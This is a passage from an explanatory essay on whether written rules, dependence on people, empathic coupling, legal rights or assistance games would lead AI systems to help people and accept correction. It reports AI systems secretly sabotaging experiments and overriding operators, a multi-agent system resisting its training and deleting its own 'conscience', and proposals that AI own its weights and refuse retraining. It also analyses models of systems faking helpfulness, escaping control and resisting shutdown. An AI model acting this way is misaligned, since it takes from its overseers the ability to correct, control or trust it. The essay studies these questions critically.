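Baines and colleagues caution that AI companies may use better methods, and none of the rules in their study concerned shutdown. Their results are compatible with Anthropic's, because Anthropic followed its documents with training that rewarded harmless behaviour, while Baines and colleagues added examples that contradicted theirs. Written rules seem to help when the rest of training agrees with them. A rule about accepting shutdown could fail if even a small part of an agent's training rewards it for carrying on.

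Comparing finished models can't settle how much the rules matter. In one scenario, Lynch and colleagues had models run an AI experiment that, according to the project's records, the models had already objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, and Google has published no rules comparable to Anthropic's or OpenAI's. No Claude model secretly sabotaged it, but neither did Google's own Gemini 3.5 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered without permission in 13 of 20 runs. It told the team each time, as the constitution requires, but it still overrode the people in charge.

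## Whether needing people would lead AI systems to benefit them

If developers can't rely on training to make an agent accept correction, perhaps its circumstances could help. Several writers have hoped that machines would treat people well because they need people for upkeep.

### From Butler's letter to a design proposal

The idea dates back to at least 1863, when the writer Samuel Butler, under the name Cellarius, sent the letter *Darwin Among the Machines* to The Press, a New Zealand newspaper. Butler predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to be kind because their existence would be "as dependent upon ours as ours is upon the lower animals". People would feed the machines, repair them and build their successors.

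Butler didn't find this reassuring. The dependence would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves, and Butler thought people would be eager to bring that about. Butler ends the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine. A version of the passage in Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) adds that the machines will "rule us with a rod of iron" and calls such a future dishonourable.

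Farmer and Belin (1990), in *Artificial Life*, made a similar forecast about organisms that people design. They pointed out that computer viruses need programmers to create them, much as many natural organisms cannot live without others. They expected an early period of symbiosis, in which people redesign artificial organisms to benefit both. Later, the organisms could come to control their own design. Farmer and Belin thought commercial pressure would push in this direction, and cited a NASA study of mining machines that would build copies of themselves on the moon.

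By 1996, members of an internet mailing list were discussing how AI systems could be deliberately designed to depend on people. One post, *controlling AI* (1996), considers the most promising suggestions to be those that make people indispensable to an AI system's "life-processes". But it warns that a very intelligent system might redesign itself, or its successors, to no longer need anyone. The post therefore favors systems that cherish people, since they would want their successors to cherish people too.

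This is a good point, and it anticipates Bostrom's argument that agents try to preserve their goals. Unlike its goals, an agent's need for a repair crew is only an inconvenience, so the agent has a reason to get rid of it.

### The argument in full

The argument from dependence needs six premises:

1. An AI system needs something, such as electricity or repairs, to achieve its aims.
2. Only people can supply it.
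3. People supply more of it, or supply it for longer, when they are better off.
4. The extra supply goes mainly to the systems that made people better off.
5. Helping people is the cheapest way for the system to secure the supply.
6. The system acts on this reason, or systems that help people outcompete those that don't.

If all six are true, the system will tend to benefit people, or at least the people it needs. Butler argued for the first two and largely assumed the other four.

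The scheduling agent shows that the first two establish little. It depends entirely on the technicians at a data centre, but they have never heard of it and will maintain the servers no matter how it treats the company's staff. Its need for electricity therefore gives it no reason to spare anyone an exhausting week of shifts. And if AI systems needed only fifty thousand engineers, that need would also give them no reason to benefit the other eight billion people.

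### Controlling people instead of helping them

Farmers depend on dairy cows and feed and protect them, but they also decide when the cows breed and die. An AI system could likewise get what it needs from people by threatening them, deceiving them or leaving them no alternative, in which case the fifth premise would be false.

Thompson (2025) argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that even an acquisitive superintelligent system might not take everything. If people can flee to a rival system, competition limits how badly each system treats them. If they are trapped with a single system, it has an interest in their total output and becomes a "rational autocrat". If the system has no long-term stake in people, they can still withhold future output, which gives it a reason to trade instead of stealing. Thompson finds that people do worse in each successive case.

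A made-up example shows how little an autocrat's self-restraint could leave people. Suppose people produce 100 units when the system takes nothing, and output falls by one unit for every percentage point it takes. Taking everything would reduce output to zero. The system gets the most by taking half, which reduces output to 50 and leaves people with 25. That is a quarter of what they would have had without the system, even though it has a strong reason to keep them working.

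An AI system's dependence on people can keep it from exterminating them without producing anything most people would call cooperation. In Thompson's cases, cooperation depends more on people's ability to leave or refuse than on the system's need for them.

### Free riding and self-sufficiency

The fourth premise fails when the benefits of helping people also go to AI systems that didn't help. Suppose one AI system spends 10 units on improving the health of the engineers who run the electricity grid. The grid becomes more reliable, which is worth 50 units in total, shared equally among 100 systems. The helpful system gets back half a unit, the same as its competitors, which spent nothing.

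The second premise can gradually become false without any AI system planning it. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to automate power stations, chip factories and repairs. Each step reduces the number of people that AI systems need, so Butler's condition for kindness holds a little less.

AI systems would probably depend on people in some ways for a long time. But people may lose their bargaining power well before AI systems stop needing them, because a system that could replace its remaining human helpers within a year has much less to lose from a conflict with them.

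### The view that need breeds conflict

In *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy*, Morris (2025) takes nearly the opposite view. Morris argues that dependence on human power grids, data and maintenance draws today's AI systems into contests that self-sufficient systems would have less reason to enter. The argument rests on a comparison with animals and plants. Animals have to eat other living things, so one creature's gain is often another's loss. Plants make their own food from sunlight and, according to Morris, compete in less hostile ways.

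This argument has some merit. If people can cut off a system's electricity, the system has a reason to secure its supply, and controlling those people is one way to do that. The agents in *Instrumental Choices* also broke rules mostly when the permitted way to finish a job was blocked, which suggests that unmet needs can make misconduct more likely.

However, the comparison with plants is less reassuring than Morris intends. Morris acknowledges that plants compete for light and water. A tree can kill the seedlings beneath it by shading them, even though it needs nothing from them. A self-sufficient AI system would have one less reason to dominate people, but also one less reason to keep them around, and it would still use land, energy and metals that people also use.

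### Rights and trade

Another approach is to create mutual benefit by law. In the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that people and AI systems with different aims are likely to end up in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would do best by permanently disempowering the other, whatever the other did, but both would be better off at peace.

Suppose, for illustration, that each side gets a payoff of 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do. A side that attacks alone gets 4, and its victim gets 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whether its opponent is peaceful (4 instead of 3) or hostile (1 instead of 0), so both attack and both get 1.

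Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. Humans and AI systems could then make many small trades that benefit both. If trade raised each side's payoff from peace from 3 to 5, attacking a peaceful partner would no longer bring a higher payoff. Each side would still do better to attack if the other attacked, so each would also need some confidence that the other would stay peaceful.

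They think a right not to suffer needless harm, like the protection some animals have, would do little to prevent war, because it creates no new gains that either side would lose by fighting.

The proposal improves on plain dependence because the benefits go to the parties that trade, as the fourth premise requires. But trade prevents an attack only while it is worth more than a successful attack would bring. In the example, the proposal fails if trade adds less than 1. Even an AI system that could do every job better than people might gain from trade, because time it spends on one job isn't available for another. However, this gain might not exceed the value of the land and electricity that people use.

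*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes that AI systems should own their weights and the computers they run on. It adds that they would have another reason to stay loyal to such an arrangement, because the law would protect them from each other. That reason doesn't depend on human labour, so it could still hold after automation. However, AI systems might be able to enforce rules among themselves without including people.

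Ownership also has serious drawbacks. An agent that owns its weights could lawfully refuse retraining or deletion, so people would give up corrigibility in the hope of good relations. The agent could also spend its earnings on power plants and repair robots until it no longer depended on people, and that dependence was what made trade attractive.

### A model of failure and restoration

The most detailed analysis of Butler's conjecture is a mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, November 2026). Like Hendrycks's argument about selection, the model is about which kinds of system become more common. It doesn't assume that AI systems think about people or want to survive.

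The basic unit is an AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power that runs one copy of a model. Instances with the same inherited policy, such as those of one model family, form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which Lo and Zhao put at three months to a year.

In each generation, an instance can spend all its resources on producing more instances, or it can use a fraction c of those resources to help people instead. Let f be the share of a lineage's instances that help.

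With probability p, a shared failure, such as a flaw in the model's weights or a power outage, stops every instance in that generation. People then restore a helpful instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. The accuracy of their targeting is s, which equals 1 if they always pick correctly and 1/2 if they ignore behaviour. The lineage can also restore some of its own instances, and h is its capacity to do so as a fraction of human capacity.

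The average number of instances that each one leaves to the next generation, measured in a convenient unit for each column, is then:

| | Normal generation | Shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful instance | 1 − c | s + h |
| Self-directed instance | 1 | 1 − s + h |

Helping is a disadvantage in normal generations and an advantage after a failure, if s is above 1/2.

Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth. Apart from a constant, this is

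p · log(1 − s + h + (2s − 1)f) + (1 − p) · log(1 − cf).

Logarithms rightly give great weight to disasters, because a lineage that dies out cannot recover. Suppose that targeting is perfect, self-restoration is impossible, c is 0.1, and two failures occur in 100 generations. A lineage that never helps dies out at the first failure. One that always helps survives, but loses 10% of its growth in each of the 98 normal generations. If only 20% of a lineage's instances help, it loses 2% in each normal generation and most of its instances in each failure, but it ends up about 170 times as large as the lineage that always helps.

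### How much helpfulness selection favours

Setting the derivative of the growth formula to zero gives the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours:

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)h/(2s − 1).

If the result is below 0, the favoured share is 0, and if it is above 1, the share is 1. The formula applies only when s is above 1/2. When s is 1/2, the helper loses something and gains nothing, so the favoured share is 0.

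The starting point is p/c, the value of helping as insurance, which is high when failures are common and helping takes little effort. Poor targeting reduces the favoured share because people mistakenly restore self-directed instances that haven't helped them. Self-restoration also reduces it because a lineage that can recover alone needs people's help less.

With p = 0.02 and c = 0.1, a failure occurs on average once in 50 generations and helping costs a tenth of an instance's resources. The results are:

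| Targeting accuracy s | Self-restoration h | Favoured share of helpful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 15% |
| 1 | above about 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | about 8% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | under 2% |
| 0.9 | above about 0.063 | 0 |
| below about 0.855 | 0 | 0 |

The last row counts most strongly against Butler's conjecture. These AI systems depend completely on people after every failure, and people correctly identify the helpful ones 85% of the time. Yet selection favours no helpfulness at all, because too much of people's help goes to unhelpful systems.

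Suppose people also give instances extra resources in normal times, with the same accuracy, and let B be this reward as a fraction of an instance's normal output. If (2s − 1)B is at least c, helping is worthwhile in every generation and selection favours lineages that always help. With s = 0.9 and c = 0.1, a reward of 12.5% is enough. People who want helpful AI systems would therefore do much better to reward help regularly than to wait for a disaster and then decide which instances to rescue.

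### How the dependence wears away

A lineage could also spend resources on its own recovery, for instance on backup sites and repair robots. Lo and Zhao find that selection then favours either helping people or self-recovery, whichever gives more restoration per unit of resources. With s = 0.9 and c = 0.1, a unit spent on helping people earns extra restoration equal to 8 times what people give to one instance. Once a unit spent on backup equipment provides more than that, helpfulness drops abruptly to zero, so observers might see little decline beforehand.

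Dependence can weaken even if the technology stays the same. If people can restore only a fixed number of instances, they can restore a smaller share of them as the AI population grows, which raises h. With s = 0.9 and h = 0.05, growth of a little over a quarter would push h past 0.063 and eliminate helpful behaviour. The change is permanent if the AI population can keep growing without people. Otherwise, later failures shrink the population and helpfulness may return.

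This dilution isn't inevitable. One software patch can repair every copy of a model, so people's capacity to fix software doesn't have to run out as copies multiply. But burnt-out hardware has to be replaced one piece at a time.

### Why people might stop checking

Targeting restoration accurately takes work, because someone has to find out which systems have really benefited people and then restore those, even when others are easier to restore. If the resulting good behaviour benefits everyone, it is what economists call a public good, since people who did none of this work benefit too.

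Lo and Zhao model whether AI systems that need people would benefit them, using two kinds of people. Some choose which systems to support and give something up to do so, while others restore systems at random. If both kinds benefit equally from helpful AI systems, the people who choose always do worse, and their numbers fall towards zero. Helpful behaviour among AI systems then disappears too.

If people who target keep some of the benefit for themselves, the outcome depends on how many of them there are. In the example with p = 0.02, c = 0.1 and no self-restoration, targeting makes no difference, even with perfect judgement, unless more than about 71% of people do it. With fewer, AI systems gain nothing by helping, so nobody benefits from checking. With more, targeting can become worthwhile and spread.

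In the model, people inherit the tendency to target, so the decline would take generations. Real societies can pay for public goods through taxes, and a government could fund inspectors or require companies to check before restoring a system. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions could change the result.

A more immediate difficulty is that the companies that own AI systems make most of these decisions, and they have reason to restore the systems that earn money. Profitable systems often benefit people, but an addictive system may also be very profitable. The company that uses the scheduling agent might rate it highly for cutting overtime costs and never ask the staff what they think of it.

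### When some helpfulness is too little

The share that is best for an AI lineage need not be enough for people. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful activity makes the human population grow faster, self-directed activity makes it grow more slowly, and both effects become stronger as AI systems become more numerous relative to people. If these effects can grow without limit, people survive in the long run only if the helpful share exceeds

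b₋/(b₊ + b₋),

where b₊ is the benefit from a unit of helpful activity and b₋ is the harm from a unit of self-directed activity. When the two are equal, half of all activity has to be helpful. A share of 20% is enough only if helpful activity does more than four times as much good as self-directed activity does harm. This result applies when AI systems can outgrow the human population even without human restoration.

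AI systems' complete dependence on people offers people some protection, but only after the human population has begun to fall. If AI systems cannot restore themselves, and fewer people have less capacity to restore them, a declining human population leaves the AI systems unable to recover from failures. The AI systems then collapse, and the human population can recover. In one simulation, the human population fell, the AI population crashed, and then both grew again.

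Enough self-restoration removes this brake. A smaller human population can restore fewer systems, so selection favours less helpfulness, which harms people further. The same feedback can work in people's favour if it starts early enough. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that differed only in when failures happened. In 52% of them, helpfulness passed the level needed for human survival within ten human generations. That figure reflects their chosen settings and isn't a forecast, but it shows how much the outcome can depend on luck.

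### Penalties and apparent compliance

People can also restrict systems that don't help, by refusing to deploy them or denying them computing power. Lo and Zhao examine this in a simpler version of the model without failures or rewards. A penalty reduces the growth of any system that people judge to be self-directed, and they judge wrongly 10% of the time. Genuine help reduces a system's growth by 10%, faking it by 15%, and spreading outside human control by 20%.

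| Penalty | Self-directed | Genuinely helpful | Faking it | Escaping control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

The numbers show relative growth, with the fastest-growing type in bold. A weak penalty reduces growth less than helping does. A very strong one hurts genuinely helpful systems, because people sometimes penalise them by mistake, while systems that fake helpfulness avoid the penalty. Genuinely helpful systems grow fastest only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%.

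Better judgement solves this problem more reliably than milder punishment. If people made mistakes 5% of the time instead of 10%, genuine help would beat faking and escape even at the maximum penalty. This assumes that a system still gives up 15% by faking, and a more capable system might give up less. Once a system gives up less by faking than by helping, no penalty in the model makes genuine help the better option.

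In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, Chakraborty (2026) also finds that both too little and too much governance can cause problems. In simulations where people and AI systems supply each other's needs, well-governed relationships were stable and seldom led to domination. But Chakraborty's equations include governance as a stabilising force, so this result follows partly from that assumption.

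Penalties may also have no lasting effect. Suppose people lose control over which systems spread and no longer favour helpful ones when restoring systems. If helping makes a system spread 5% less per AI generation, and there are 50 AI generations in a human one, the ratio of always-helpful systems to self-directed ones falls to about 8% of its starting value in one human generation.

### The assumptions that carry the result

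Selection favours partial helpfulness only if instances in a lineage act independently, so that some help while others don't. Copies of a language model share their weights and may behave alike, so Lo and Zhao also consider the case where all copies do the same thing in each generation. Selection then favours either complete helpfulness or none. With p = 0.02, c = 0.1, s = 0.9 and no self-restoration, the favoured share falls from about 8% when instances act independently to zero when they all act alike.

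The insurance argument also requires failures that stop every instance at once and that people must repair. Nobody has good data on how often such failures happen. If p were 0.001 instead of 0.02 and the cost of helping stayed the same, the favoured share could not exceed 1%, however accurate the targeting.

The slow pace of selection is another reason for caution. In three simulated cases, a population that had become helpful under human control took a median of 600 to 2,200 AI generations to come close to its favoured share after the control ended. With six-month generations, that is 300 to 1,100 years. Developers will redesign their systems many times before then, so their choices probably matter more than this kind of selection over the next few decades. The model is more useful for showing the direction of competition's effects than for predicting the final outcome.

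Lo and Zhao tested how restrictive their conditions are by drawing 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative, always assuming no self-restoration. The favoured share was high enough for human survival in 2.4% of the combinations. More frequent failures, more accurate targeting, less burdensome helping and a lower required share each raised this figure to between 5.5% and 20.1%, and all four changes together raised it to 99.7%. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges and are not probabilities of survival.

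Adding rewards worth 20% of an instance's normal output was alone enough to raise the figure from 2.4% to 36.4%. Self-restoration had the opposite effect. With h at only 0.1 and no rewards, selection favoured no helpfulness at all in 95% of the combinations.

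## Agents whose own needs include the needs of others

An AI system that needs people for upkeep may look after them only because they are useful, as a farmer looks after dairy cows. Some neuroscientists have proposed building machines for which another's distress counts as part of their own. Such a machine would have a reason to help even people it does not need.

### Machines with something to lose

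*Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (Man and Damasio, 2019) argues that an intelligent machine should have self-preservation as a goal of its own, as living things do. Animals stay alive through homeostasis, which keeps quantities such as body temperature within safe limits. Man and Damasio think an animal's feelings reflect how well this is going. They propose robots with soft bodies full of sensors, so that a robot could detect a cut and arrange a repair. A robot that could come to harm might develop something like feelings and care about what it does.

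A robot that cares about itself won't necessarily care about anyone else, so Man and Damasio also link it to other people's feelings. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* quotes their two rules for robots, "Feel good" and "Feel empathy". Man and Damasio expect a robot with real feelings to behave ethically if the link is "obligatory", meaning the robot cannot ignore it.

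Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) criticise other work on artificial empathy for focusing on recognising emotions and performing a suitable response. They think this encourages sociopathic behaviour, since a machine can read distress accurately and still be indifferent to it. Damasio tells Crable in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* that an empathic system must act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

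Researchers can test part of this idea without settling whether a machine could feel anything. They only need to give a program a quantity to keep steady and let another agent's condition disturb that quantity.

### Reward as a return to a set point

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, trained simple homeostatic agents, meaning agents that earn reward by keeping an internal quantity near a set point. Here the quantity is energy. An agent's drive, D, measures how far its energy is from the set point, for example as the square of the distance. The reward is the fall in drive from one step to the next:

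reward = β(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁),

where β is a positive constant that sets the scale.

Suppose the set point is 0, β is 100 and a meal adds 0.1 to the agent's energy. If a hungry agent at −0.5 eats, its drive falls from 0.25 to 0.16 and it earns a reward of 9. If an agent already at 0 eats, its drive rises to 0.01 and it earns a reward of −1. Eating therefore stops benefiting this agent once its energy reaches the set point, whereas Omohundro's chess robot always gains from another game.

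Coupling adds the partner's drive to the agent's own:

D = D(self) + w · D(partner).

Yoshida and Man set w to 0.5, so the partner's hunger counted half as much as the agent's own.

### Sharing food

The simplest task imitates experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has food and at each step either eats or passes food to a partner, which can do nothing for itself. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy becomes low with a probability of 0.1 per step, and only food restores it. Yoshida and Man trained the possessor 20 times in each of four conditions:

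| Condition | Sees the partner's energy | Partner's hunger adds to its drive | Learned to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No empathy | No | No | No |
| Seeing only | Yes | No | No |
| Coupling only | No | Yes | Yes, but often gave more than necessary |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes, with more help when the partner was hungry |

An agent's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.0 when it is low. If a well-fed possessor passes food to a hungry partner, it runs a 10% risk of becoming hungry itself, which raises its expected drive by about 0.29. Without coupling, it gets nothing in return. With coupling, relieving the partner's hunger also lowers the possessor's own drive by about 1.47, which outweighs the expected increase. When both are hungry, eating lowers the possessor's drive by twice as much as passing does, so it has reason to feed itself first.

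The pattern was the same when agents had to carry food along a line or move around an open field. In one version of the line task, the agent had to infer its partner's energy from an outward "expression", which it learned to do from how its own expressions matched its own energy. Pairs lasted about 350 steps when the agent could only read its partner, about 2,100 with coupling alone, and up to about 2,800 with both. A partner that starts at the set point and never eats lasts about 333 steps, so partners in the read-only pairs evidently got little or no food.

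### Did the agents already depend on each other?

In the first task, the episode ended for both agents if either stayed hungry for ten steps in a row, so the possessor could not keep running unless the partner ate. The task therefore seems to test dependence. Without coupling, the possessor still let the partner starve.

The test is weaker than it looks, because the possessor needed its partner to keep running, but the reward formula gives nothing for running longer. Without discounting, the rewards over an episode sum to β times the difference between the first and last values of the drive. An agent that ends well fed after 20 steps therefore gets the same total reward as one that ends well fed after 2,000. With discounting, ending an episode has the same effect as freezing the drive at its last value forever, so a well-fed agent still loses nothing by stopping.

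An agent that earned a reward for every step would have had a reason to share even without coupling. But it could have shared just enough, leaving the partner hungry for nine steps at a time and feeding it before the tenth. A coupled agent that can see its partner has a reason to act as soon as the partner becomes hungry.

The open-field task comes closer to real dependence. Either agent can have an accident and be unable to move until the other brings food, so each can benefit from keeping its partner alive. Without coupling, the agents still didn't share. However, each agent has an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and with the discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away is worth less than a ten-thousandth of an immediate one. The result therefore suggests that a distant need has little effect on a short-sighted agent, but it doesn't show that an agent that plans far ahead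 would ignore a partner it was going to need.

### Cutting the connection

*Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) removes this complication by letting the agent's episode continue after its partner dies. The agent follows a hand-written program and doesn't learn. The program predicts the agent's internal state several steps ahead and picks the actions with the best predicted result. The agent's distress is its own shortfall from a set point plus λ times its partner's shortfall, so λ plays the same role as w.

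In a one-step task, the agent has an energy of 0.55, its partner has 0.20, and the agent holds a single item of food. Eating the food leaves the agent at 0.79 and its partner at 0.19, while passing it on leaves them at 0.54 and 0.44. By exact calculation, the agent eats if λ, the weight on its partner's shortfall, is below about 0.91 and shares if λ is higher. The partner's shortfall has to count almost as much as the agent's own for the agent to share here, even though the partner is much hungrier.

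A longer task required the agent to fetch food from one end of a corridor and carry it past a hazard to the other. The coupled agent delivered the food after nine steps. The uncoupled agent ate it, even when the agent could read its partner's state. The coupled agent stopped helping when Sanyal switched off the coupling and changed nothing else in the program, and also when it received an incorrect reading of its partner's energy.

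Coupling didn't guarantee help either. When living and moving used little energy, the agent helped at every tested λ from 0.25 upwards. When they used a medium or high amount, it never helped, even with λ at 1. Perhaps a rescue was impossible in the time available, but a person relying on such an agent would still lose its help when conditions got harder.

Sanyal accepts that, without coupling, seeing the partner could not have affected the agent's decisions in this program. Likewise, agents helped in both experiments because the designers had made the partner's hunger bad for them. In Yoshida and Man's formula, adding the partner's drive is mathematically the same as rewarding the agent for the partner's recovery. Sanyal argues that the new design is different because the planner has no separate term for the partner's welfare. But one of the four quantities in the planner's score is the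 combined distress, so the partner's shortfall lowers the score directly. The more informative findings concern how strong the coupling has to be and what breaks it.

### Needing someone and sharing their need

An agent's needs are coupled to another's when the other's distress also distresses the agent. A baby's crying distresses its mother, for example, even though she doesn't depend on the baby to survive. Coupling gives the agent a reason to relieve the other's distress. Dependence alone may not, since a farmer who needs cows may lose nothing when they suffer. An AI coupled to humans would still have this reason if robots did all its maintenance.

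Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, rely on both. They expect vulnerable agents to help others whose survival keeps their own options open. They think an agent that finds others reliable and easy to coordinate with might eventually start to treat them as part of itself. Neither food-sharing experiment tested whether this happens. If an agent included people in its "self" because they were reliable, it might also exclude them when they became unpredictable.

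They also cite a simulation in which an agent gave up some of its own freedom of movement to give a pet more. The agent had no explicit goal of helping, but it sought variety in everything it represented, including the pet's states. The pet's freedom was therefore part of what the agent was trying to increase, so this is another case of coupling.

A coupled agent can still go wrong, because it acts on a measure of distress rather than on what the person wants. A scheduling agent coupled to its staff's reports of exhaustion could lower its error signal by giving them lighter shifts, but also by making exhaustion harder to report. It might refuse extra hours to someone who wanted the money, unless it also treated requests as evidence of what people need.

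The agent might even weaken the link, because setting w to 0 would immediately lower its drive whenever somebody was in distress. An agent that judged future outcomes by its present values would leave w alone, so a designer would have to build that kind of agent or prevent the agent from changing w.

### Hinton's maternal instincts

In August 2025 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton made a similar proposal to a much wider audience. He expects capable AI agents to try to stay alive and gain control, and doubts that people can keep much smarter systems submissive. Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton instead suggests giving AI systems "maternal instincts", so that they care about people even after becoming more powerful. Hinton's model is "a mother being controlled by her baby", the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent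 being controls a more intelligent one.

The comparison is useful because it clearly separates care from dependence, but it is less convincing as an example of control. A baby can make its mother get up at night but cannot stop her from taking away the scissors. A system with maternal instincts might be kind to people and still overrule them, including when they asked it to shut down. In a related objection, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li calls the mother-and-baby framing wrong and wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who runs the AI company Softmax, would rather build collaborative relationships between people and AI systems than try to instil human values.

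Hinton expects most caring systems to keep the instinct because they wouldn't want people to die. This is Bostrom's argument about goal preservation, with a hopeful conclusion. But a system whose care is slightly misdirected would have the same reason to resist correction. Hinton also admits that it isn't clear how to build the instinct. TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) reports that Hinton repeated the proposal in New York in 2026 and that cognitive scientists disagreed over it.

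### Raising AI systems

In *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, Mossakowski and Grass (2026) propose that people treat AI systems as parents treat their children. Their "autonomy-supporting parenting" starts with strong guidance and gradually lets the system make more decisions. Developers would negotiate with the system instead of controlling it, and would aim for values it holds as its own. They would include its preferences in its training rewards and discuss updates with it instead of announcing a shutdown.

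Mossakowski and Grass argue that control would have to succeed forever, whereas a gradual transfer lets mistakes happen early, when they are easier to repair. They predict that systems raised this way would deceive less, exploit faulty rewards less and judge new situations better. Researchers could test these predictions by raising some copies of a model this way and training others conventionally.

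The evidence so far is a single case. Cade, a system of several agents built on Claude, emailed Mossakowski and Grass after reading an early version of their paper. At first its operator approved every outside action, but over about three months the operator came to let it write and send emails independently. The operator confirmed Cade's account of how it works, but most of the evidence about its values comes from Cade itself.

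Cade logs occasions when Claude's training conflicts with a position that Cade has written down, and it had held its position once and given way six times. Mossakowski and Grass suggest this log as a first measure of the strength of an AI system's "ego". This shows a difficulty with the method, because a system would score higher by getting better at resisting its training, which might include training to accept shutdown. Cade also reported deleting more than 500 lines from the part of itself that acts as its conscience.

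Children usually have some capacity for sympathy before their parents begin to raise them. Mossakowski and Grass acknowledge that much of a child's structure is innate, and that an AI system's own values might not suit people. A system with no capacity for sympathy could behave well for as long as good behaviour earned it more autonomy.

### Would a homeostatic agent accept shutdown?

The most serious objection to vulnerable machines is that they have self-preservation built in. Man and Damasio intend this, although they think empathy would keep such robots from being dangerous. Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown, but reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be even more dangerous.

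The objection holds for these proposals but not for homeostatic reward in general. Under Yoshida and Man's formula, an agent at its set point loses nothing by being switched off. At an energy of −0.7 its drive is 0.49, and with β at 100 it could gain up to 49 in reward by staying on and eating. A starving agent has a much stronger reason to resist being switched off than a well-fed one, so operators could make the agent easier to switch off by keeping its battery charged.

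Coupling can give an agent a reason to keep running even when its own needs are met. Suppose the agent is well fed but its partner's energy is −0.8. The partner then adds 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.32 to the agent's drive, and the agent could earn up to 32 by staying on to help. If the scheduling agent were coupled to staff who were always a little tired, it would always have some reason to stay, even though the newer system would treat them better, because the formula counts only improvements that happen while the old agent is running. A designer could also count the staff's condition after the handover, which would make a better successor a reason to leave.

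Concern for others already seems to have this effect in language models. In SURVAIVAL, for example, a coding agent kept its memory when it held a clinic's notes.

The 2025 proposal by Christov-Moore and colleagues would create a stronger incentive because it adds a drive for "empowerment", roughly the range of future states that an agent can influence. This is close to the definition of power in the theorems on power-seeking, so the agent would seek power by design. It would also avoid shutdown even when nothing else was wrong, because a stopped agent has no empowerment. Christov-Moore and colleagues hope that experience of irreversible damage would make such agents cautious about drastic actions. But permanent deletion is also irreversible, so the same caution would give the agent a reason not to accept it.

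These are predictions from the formulas. Neither Yoshida and Man nor Sanyal gave their agents an off switch.

### From energy levels to language models

The agents in these experiments had a single energy level, a few possible actions and one partner. A language model runs on electricity, but it has no internal quantity that it must keep steady to work well. A developer could add an energy reading to its prompt, but the model might just imitate a hungry character. Changing the reward in training is more promising, though it doesn't guarantee that the model will learn the intended goal.

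Telling a model to be empathetic doesn't seem to be enough. Roshni Lulla, a psychology researcher at the University of Southern California, tells Crable that chatbots readily adopt antisocial personalities when prompted, but that strongly prosocial prompts had less effect and left them "kind of neutral".

Reading people's needs would be harder too. Yoshida and Man's agents could learn to read a partner's hunger by studying their own only because both agents expressed it in exactly the same way. A language model has no exhaustion of its own to compare with a nurse's, and people can hide or exaggerate how exhausted they are.

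When an agent's needs include those of more than one person, somebody also has to decide whose distress counts and how much. With 200 employees, the scheduling agent can't spare everyone the night shift, and the people who complain most may get the best rota. The combined needs of everyone else could outweigh the operations manager's wish to replace the agent.

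## Agents that depend on human judgement about their goals

An agent coupled to people's distress judges how they are doing by a fixed measure, so it may overrule anyone who disagrees with that measure. In Stuart Russell's proposal, as restated in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the agent instead starts out unsure what people prefer and has to learn this from their behaviour.

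Researchers model the idea as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share one reward function but only the person knows what it is.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a very simple case. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person it doesn't know. It has three options:

- **Act:** take the action without giving the person a chance to intervene. This is worth whatever the action is worth to the person.
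- **Switch off:** do nothing, which is worth 0.
- **Defer:** propose the action and wait. The person either lets it go ahead or switches the robot off.

Suppose the scheduling agent has drawn up a radically new rota. It assigns probability 0.6 to the rota being worth +10 to the operations manager and probability 0.4 to it being worth −20. The expected value of acting is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. A manager who always judges correctly would approve a good rota and block a bad one, so the expected value of deferring to such a manager is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

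An agent that depends on human judgement about its goal keeps its off switch working because doing so serves that goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the agent never loses by deferring to a human who perfectly judges its proposed action. It expects to gain by deferring whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

The agent gains from deferring because the manager's decision depends on the rota's value. If a coin toss decided instead, deferring would be worth −1, and the agent would do better to switch itself off.

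The agent would gain nothing by tricking the manager into approving a bad rota, since its payoff is the rota's value, not the approval. It might still gain by changing what people want. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, notes that an agent could have an incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy, and a working off switch wouldn't remove that incentive.

### Confident agents and fallible people

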